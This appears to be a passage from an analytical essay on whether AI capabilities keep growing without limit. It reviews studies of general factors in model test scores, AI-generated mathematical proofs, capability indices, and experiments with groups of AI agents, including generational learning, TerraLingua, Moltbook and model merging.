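The further-gains view predicts progress across many fields, so it matters whether a model that is better at one task tends to be better at others. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and statisticians can summarise part of this pattern with a general factor, a single number that accounts for much of the variation in scores.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation among AI models, compared with 40–50% among people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 newer models on ten tests.

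A general factor in AI models' test scores may show less than it appears to, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. Developers use more computing power and better methods each year and try to improve all the main scores, which would create a general factor even if the abilities were unrelated. Similarly, among children aged three to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabularies both grow with age.

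Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how much of the pattern is due to the models' age. Among 96 versions of leading models with results on 12 tests, the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the tests had in common. Release date alone explained about half of the differences in that factor. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share fell to roughly 60%, so models of the same age also tend to be good or bad at many things at once. Still, using several factors predicted a model's score on a new test slightly better than using one, although this depended on the prediction method.

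Models' scores on different tests may be becoming less correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four tests among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after developers introduced models that reason at length. The newer models had improved more in mathematics and hard science than in general knowledge. The two percentages come from only eight and four models, respectively, so the decline could easily be a coincidence.

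Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor they found general intelligence, partly because the tests were too similar. Language models now score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't accept those scores as evidence of general intelligence either.

Models trained in only one field provide a more direct test of breadth. The 20 models in Shan Yang's study had practised on mathematics, with very little physics as far as their developers have disclosed. Sixteen of them already had enough space to finish nearly all their answers, and all 16 became more accurate on the physics problems they finished, by about three percentage points on average. The skill therefore carried over only slightly, to a field that uses a lot of mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning learned this way helps much less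 with general questions than with problems whose answers a program can check.

Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Epoch assumes that ability is one quantity, which lets it compare models that took different tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In data up to the end of 2025, the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year.

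These figures show that progress on tests continued at a steady pace through 2026. They can't show how much more intelligent the newest models are, because the index, like an IQ scale, has no true zero. A single score also hides uneven progress, since it could rise even if a model improved enormously in mathematics and hardly at all elsewhere.

### New mathematics

A proof of an open question is better evidence of novelty than a test score, because a model can't have read the answer. Genewein and colleagues list several such results from 2026. One, which OpenAI announced in September, is a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down within a finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. AI systems have also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption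 about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve.

In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If such a proof passes, it is almost certainly correct, and mathematicians only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Somebody still has to check the results without a formal proof, which OpenAI warned could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

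The same caution applies to the other results. The proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is written in Lean, while Genewein and colleagues describe the refutations of the exponential time hypothesis only as candidates. People have published many wrong proofs of famous statements, and a model that writes hundreds of papers can produce wrong proofs much faster than experts can read them.

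Even the computer-checked results among these are difficult to reconcile with the idea that language models just retrieve information, because retrieval can't produce a proof that nobody had found before.

They are easier to reconcile with the idea that practice mainly brings out what a base model can already do. If a model finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts. A program that checks proofs can identify a correct one among the failures, and developers can use it to train the next model. A system can therefore keep adding to knowledge even if each round of practice only makes rare successes more common.

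This depends on having a reliable check, as most of the other impressive results on Genewein and colleagues' list do. Developers used AI to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and to find nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. In both cases, running the software shows fairly quickly whether the work succeeded. An exception on the list is AI systems that suggest new uses for existing drugs, which only slow trials can confirm.

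The number of theorems doesn't show how original they are either. A mathematician can prove hundreds of new results by applying standard methods to slightly different problems, and one new concept, such as the derivative, can matter more than all of them. Go professionals recognised that AlphaGo's successors had found new ideas because they could use those ideas in their own games. Mathematicians will need time to find out whether the 2026 proofs contain similarly new ideas. If the proofs turn out to be ingenious combinations of known techniques, they will have extended human knowledge much as Cannell expected, though faster than most people expected.

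### Passing the best humans

Even if the proofs are correct, and AI systems do better research than the best people in every field within a few years, that wouldn't by itself refute the ceiling view. In Cannell's scaling relation, capability depends on how much experience a mind can draw on. Language models have been trained on far more text than any person could read, and newer ones have also been trained on huge numbers of practice problems. A system with so much more experience ought to outperform any one person, even without any new way of learning. Large human organisations also outperform every individual, and nobody takes that as evidence of a new kind of mind.

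To find a new scaling relation, we would have to see how results change as the inputs grow. Suppose a research community's useful discoveries double whenever its total experience increases tenfold. A machine with 1,000 times as much experience as the community would make 8 times as many discoveries. The table compares this machine with one that follows the same rule but gets ten times as much out of its experience, and one whose discoveries grow in direct proportion to its experience. All the figures are invented.

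| Experience, compared with the human community | Discoveries under the old rule | Same rule, ten times as effective | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| 10,000 times | 16 | 160 | 800 |
| 100,000 times | 32 | 320 | 8,000 |

All three machines are far ahead of people in every row. Only the third has a new scaling relation, and the first row alone isn't enough to tell it from the second. The second machine would show that there had been a lot of headroom, which many defenders of the ceiling view already accept.

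Epoch's index allows a rough version of this comparison. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute (hardware and algorithms together) has been increasing about tenfold a year. If so, each tenfold increase has recently added about 14 points, as we would expect if a single rule still held. The faster rise after April 2024 might mean that the rule had changed, that developers were spending more, or that training models to reason had made the same computing more effective, as in the second machine. A point on the index doesn't represent a fixed amount of knowledge, so the line could also stay straight even if the rule changed.

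## Groups of AI agents that share what they learn

Most tests examine one AI model at a time, but a culture depends on how learners pass on what they learn to one another. Developers now run large numbers of AI agents, language models that can use tools, keep notes and carry out long tasks without someone prompting every step. If these agents learn from one another as people do, they could build a culture of their own. They could also share knowledge in ways that people can't, such as merging their weights, so groups of agents are a natural place to look for a second cultural transition.

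### Earlier leaps as new kinds of group

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group that could do what its members couldn't do alone, rather than from an upgrade to individual brains. Primates, they say, became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let people build on knowledge without rediscovering it. Later, writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of the people in them. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, so Evans and colleagues consider the system more intelligent than he was.

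Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this sequence. An agent with a difficult task can already make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A copy whose part is too hard could do the same. The researchers imagine eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of agents, and they expect intelligence to grow as a city does, rather than as a single mind that leaves everyone else behind.

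This argument supports part of each view. It includes Cannell's claim that people owe their success to being connected. James Evans had earlier co-written the article that compared language models to markets and bureaucracies. But if the argument is right, leaps of this sort have happened several times and another is coming, so Cannell is wrong that the transition "only happens once".

It's less clear that these leaps were changes in kind. Cannell, for instance, counts writing as part of the original transition. An agent that splits up a task and combines the results works much like a company hiring more staff, though far more quickly. The primate example is also awkward, because Evans and colleagues cite the psychologist Robin Dunbar, who linked larger groups to a larger neocortex. Group life may have been the reason for the change, but individual brains also improved.

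### Debates inside a single model

Evans and colleagues think reasoning is social even when one model does it alone. Their evidence is a study two of them co-wrote, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). It compares models that reason at length with similar models that don't, on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. An AI judge read each model's working and counted signs of conversation, such as asking and answering a question, changing perspective or disagreeing.

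Kim and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which developers built from the same base model. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, they found that R1's output was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions followed by answers. On one chemistry problem, R1 repeatedly generated objections to its own suggestions, while V3 went straight to a wrong answer.

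To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller model's internal activity while it played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activity that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". Over 1,024 puzzles, strengthening this pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

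Kim and colleagues also trained a small base model on Countdown, rewarding it only for correct answers and proper formatting. It questioned and contradicted itself more often as its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. In another test, models studied correct solutions before they started to practise, with one model given dialogues and another given monologues. After 40 steps of practice, the model that had studied dialogues solved 38% of the puzzles, and the one that had studied monologues solved 28%. With a different base model, the scores were 40% and 18% after 150 steps.

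Evans and colleagues write that this conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems, but the experiments don't show that much. Kim and colleagues intervened only on models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, mostly in an arithmetic game, while R1 has 671 billion. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle, and a single reasoner can check its own work without simulating a group. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the model simulates a group or a single mind that argues with itself.

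Even if the debates are real, the same weights produce every side of them. Debating may help a model use what it has learned, but it doesn't bring in anyone else's experience, which is what culture added in Cannell's relation.

### Learners that start again each generation

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested whether artificial learners can improve over generations. Their agents learned by trial and reward on three small tasks: working out a hidden sequence of digits, visiting goals on a grid in the right order, and finding a short route between cities without being able to see them all.

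Each new agent could watch agents from the previous generation at work but had no access to their weights. It saw them less and less often, until it had to act alone. Cook and colleagues then compared the latest generation with a single agent that had as much experience as all the generations combined.

The generations did better on every task. In one version of the digit task, they needed only one round of passing on skills to beat an agent that had trained for five times as long as one generation.

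By Cannell's relation, a single long-lived agent should do at least as well as a series of generations, because it loses nothing, while a newcomer picks up only part of what others know by watching them. Cook and colleagues explain that the single agent did worse because a lone learner tends to settle too early on the first methods that work. A newcomer can copy what its predecessors do well without being stuck with their habits. Erasing part of a single agent's network also helped, and combining this with generations worked better than either method alone.

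Cannell expects AI systems to gain a great deal from not dying. These results suggest that starting again with a new agent also has advantages, at least for small networks trained in this way. Developers could get the same benefit by keeping the old agent and training a new one beside it.

In one version of the experiment, agents first practised with an artificial demonstrator that made mistakes. If it made too many, the agents learned nothing useful from watching it, but if it made too few, they came to depend on copying and explored too little to improve on what they saw. Similarly, perfect copying in Henrich's model leaves no room for new ideas.

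This is cultural accumulation in machines, but on a very small scale. Cook and colleagues report groups of three to eight agents. In one version of the route task, generations after the second improved little. The experiment therefore shows that machines can start to accumulate skills, which both views allow, but not that they can continue without an evident limit.

### Notes that outlive their authors

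Language models begin with far more knowledge than Cook's agents, so they might sustain a richer culture. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world designed to test this. Each run began with 20 agents, all using the same language model, on a 50-by-50 grid. The agents needed food and lived for at most 100 steps. They could talk to their neighbours, produce offspring and leave written notes that others could read and edit. The model's weights never changed, so anything the agents learned could outlast them only through messages and notes.

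The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. Another AI model then read the records and worked out which notes built on earlier ones. In the standard version, where food was scarce, the longest chain averaged 175 notes. One chain began with greetings and offers to cooperate, and led to a protocol for sharing energy and then a detailed master plan. When agents could write notes but no agent could see them afterwards, the chains stayed short.

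The table gives averages for four of the versions. The complexity score reflects features of the writing, such as vocabulary and sentence structure.

| Version | Steps the population lasted | Notes per agent | Complexity of the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.68 |
| Agents told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 0.63 |
| Notes nobody could see | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.60 |

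Agents told to be creative wrote the most, but they neglected to gather food and reproduce, and soon died out. *TerraLingua* concludes that a culture needs a balance, with enough scarcity to make cooperation worthwhile, written notes that everyone can use, and not too much for each agent to think about.

The evidence on scarcity is weaker than it looks. With plentiful food, the longest chain averaged only 102 notes, which *TerraLingua* takes as a sign that the agents rarely built on earlier work. But those populations died out about four times as quickly as those in the standard version. Their longest chains grew by about one note every four steps, compared with one every nine or ten, so they may have built on one another's notes faster while they lasted. These agents also had a longer memory, which made populations die out sooner even when food was scarce.

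More seriously, the notes don't seem to have made the agents more capable. The populations that couldn't see any notes survived the longest, which *TerraLingua* attributes to their having less to think about. Human culture, by contrast, let people live in the Arctic. If a group's writings grow longer and more elaborate but don't help it survive, it's hard to tell whether the group has accumulated knowledge or only text. The AI judge's novelty scores don't help much either, since it gave full marks to a note that read "Hello, I'm alive!", presumably because no agent had written one like it before.

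### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, is a much larger test. By April 2026 it had over two million agents. Many of them run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stores an agent's character and memory in text files. The agent reads these files at the start of each session and can rewrite them, so it can carry lessons into later sessions even though its weights don't change.

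In *Autoreflection* (2026), the philosopher Holly Lewis studied 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's first twelve days. She found agents putting human ideas to practical use. Islamic scholars judge whether a saying of Muhammad is authentic by examining the chain of people who passed it on, and agents adapted this method to check whether a piece of software or a stored memory could be trusted. They also used the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after every plank has been replaced, to consider whether an agent stays the same from one session to the next.

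This looks like culture, but it's difficult to say how much of it the agents created. Lewis points out that they draw on human ideas from their training or their users. The file that describes an agent's character is usually stored on its owner's computer, where the owner can edit it, so even an agent that posts by itself may be acting out a character that its owner wrote. A person can also pose as an agent. Lewis chose three agents whose records ruled this out, but three cases can't show how much of the rest of the site's culture came from people.

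Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, asked whether Moltbook was collectively intelligent, meaning that the group could do better than its best member working alone. This question depends less on where the ideas came from. They posted problems from accounts they had created to look like ordinary agents, and did not steer the discussion that followed.

The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. Li and colleagues compared the discussions with answers from two models that agents on the site often use.

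| Who answered | Correct on all 2,158 questions | Correct on the 35 questions that got comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 15.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| At least one Moltbook comment | 0.19% | 11.4% |
| The Moltbook discussion as a whole | 0.14% | 8.6% |

The group did very badly on the full set, mainly because 98.4% of the questions got no comments. Of the 35 questions that did get comments, four had at least one correct comment, while GPT-5.2 got five right and Claude got seven. These numbers are too small to show that the commenters were worse than the models. But discussion didn't help the commenters, since only three of the discussions reached the right answer. Li and colleagues also removed the comments that gave an answer outright and showed the rest to nine models. Three then did better on the questions, one did the same and five did worse.

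Easier tasks showed that the agents failed mostly by not replying. Li and colleagues posted 103 school mathematics problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments, so that an agent had to combine what several others had written. No agent answered 93 of them, but agents made 12 attempts at the other ten and got 11 right. In 50 other threads, agents only had to read the last number and continue counting. Thirty-five got no replies, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the rest gave a correct next number.

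The agents could evidently solve problems together but seldom tried. Across the site, even popular posts mostly drew single replies and didn't start conversations. Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers alone don't produce collective intelligence. Two million agents that barely respond to one another have little more to draw on than one agent. *N* in Cannell's relation therefore can't simply be a headcount, as the human experiments on numbers of teachers had already suggested.

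The Moltbook result is much weaker evidence about what organised groups of agents can do. Moltbook did not reward agents for answering exam questions, and strangers on a human social network would probably ignore most such questions too. A company gives its employees roles, shared goals and a reason to read one another's work, and developers can do the same for agents. A fairer test of the further-gains view would use a group of agents organised to solve problems.

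### Merging trained models

In all these experiments, agents learned from one another through actions or words. Developers can also combine trained models directly, which nobody can do with brains. The simplest way is to average their weights. In *Model Soups*, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) trained many copies of image-recognition models on the same task with different settings, then averaged the copies that worked well together. The merged models beat the best single copies by less than one percentage point. That gain is useful because a merged model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one, but it's closer to copying the best learner than to adding up what all of them learned.

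Other researchers have merged models with different skills. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained copies of a model on different tasks, then subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights to find what the training had changed. They added the changes from several tasks to the original model. The merged model could do all of the tasks, but usually somewhat less well than the copies trained on each one, and the gap tended to grow as they added more tasks.

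Both methods work because the models started as copies of the same model. Networks that start from different random weights tend to store the same knowledge in different places, so averaging their weights usually destroys what each has learned.

Developers can also merge models repeatedly during training. Google has improved the word suggestions on its phone keyboard by having many phones train copies of a small model on what their users type, and then averaging the changes. Each copy benefits from what people type on other phones. But this method normally does no better than training one model on all the data in one place, which suggests that it raises *s* in Cannell's relation without changing the relation's form.

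These results are modest compared with what merging might do in theory. The experiments involved skills that developers already knew how to train, such as recognising objects. Combining discoveries would be harder because a finding in one field often matters to another only after someone has worked out the connection, which averaging weights doesn't do.

### Ability and the size of the group

None of these experiments measures how a group's ability changes with the number of agents and the number of generations. Cook and colleagues used only a few small group sizes, *TerraLingua* began every run with 20 agents, and Li and colleagues tested one very large site at one size. This relationship matters more than any single score. In the earlier models of copying and merging, a group of 1,000 agents would gain less than three times as much in each round as a group of 10 if everyone only copied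 the best member, but a hundred times as much if they could combine everything they had learned separately.

The comparison would also have to account for computing power. A thousand agents use far more of it than one, and a single model also does better if it can make a thousand attempts and has a way to pick the best. Cook and colleagues dealt with this by giving their single agent the same total experience as the generations combined, but the Moltbook test compared a whole site with models answering alone.

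None of these studies gave the same tasks to groups of people. The human experiments that varied the number of teachers used different tasks and at most five teachers, far fewer than a thousand. Without human groups for comparison, a steep rise in agents' performance with group size might show only that any large group does well on the task.
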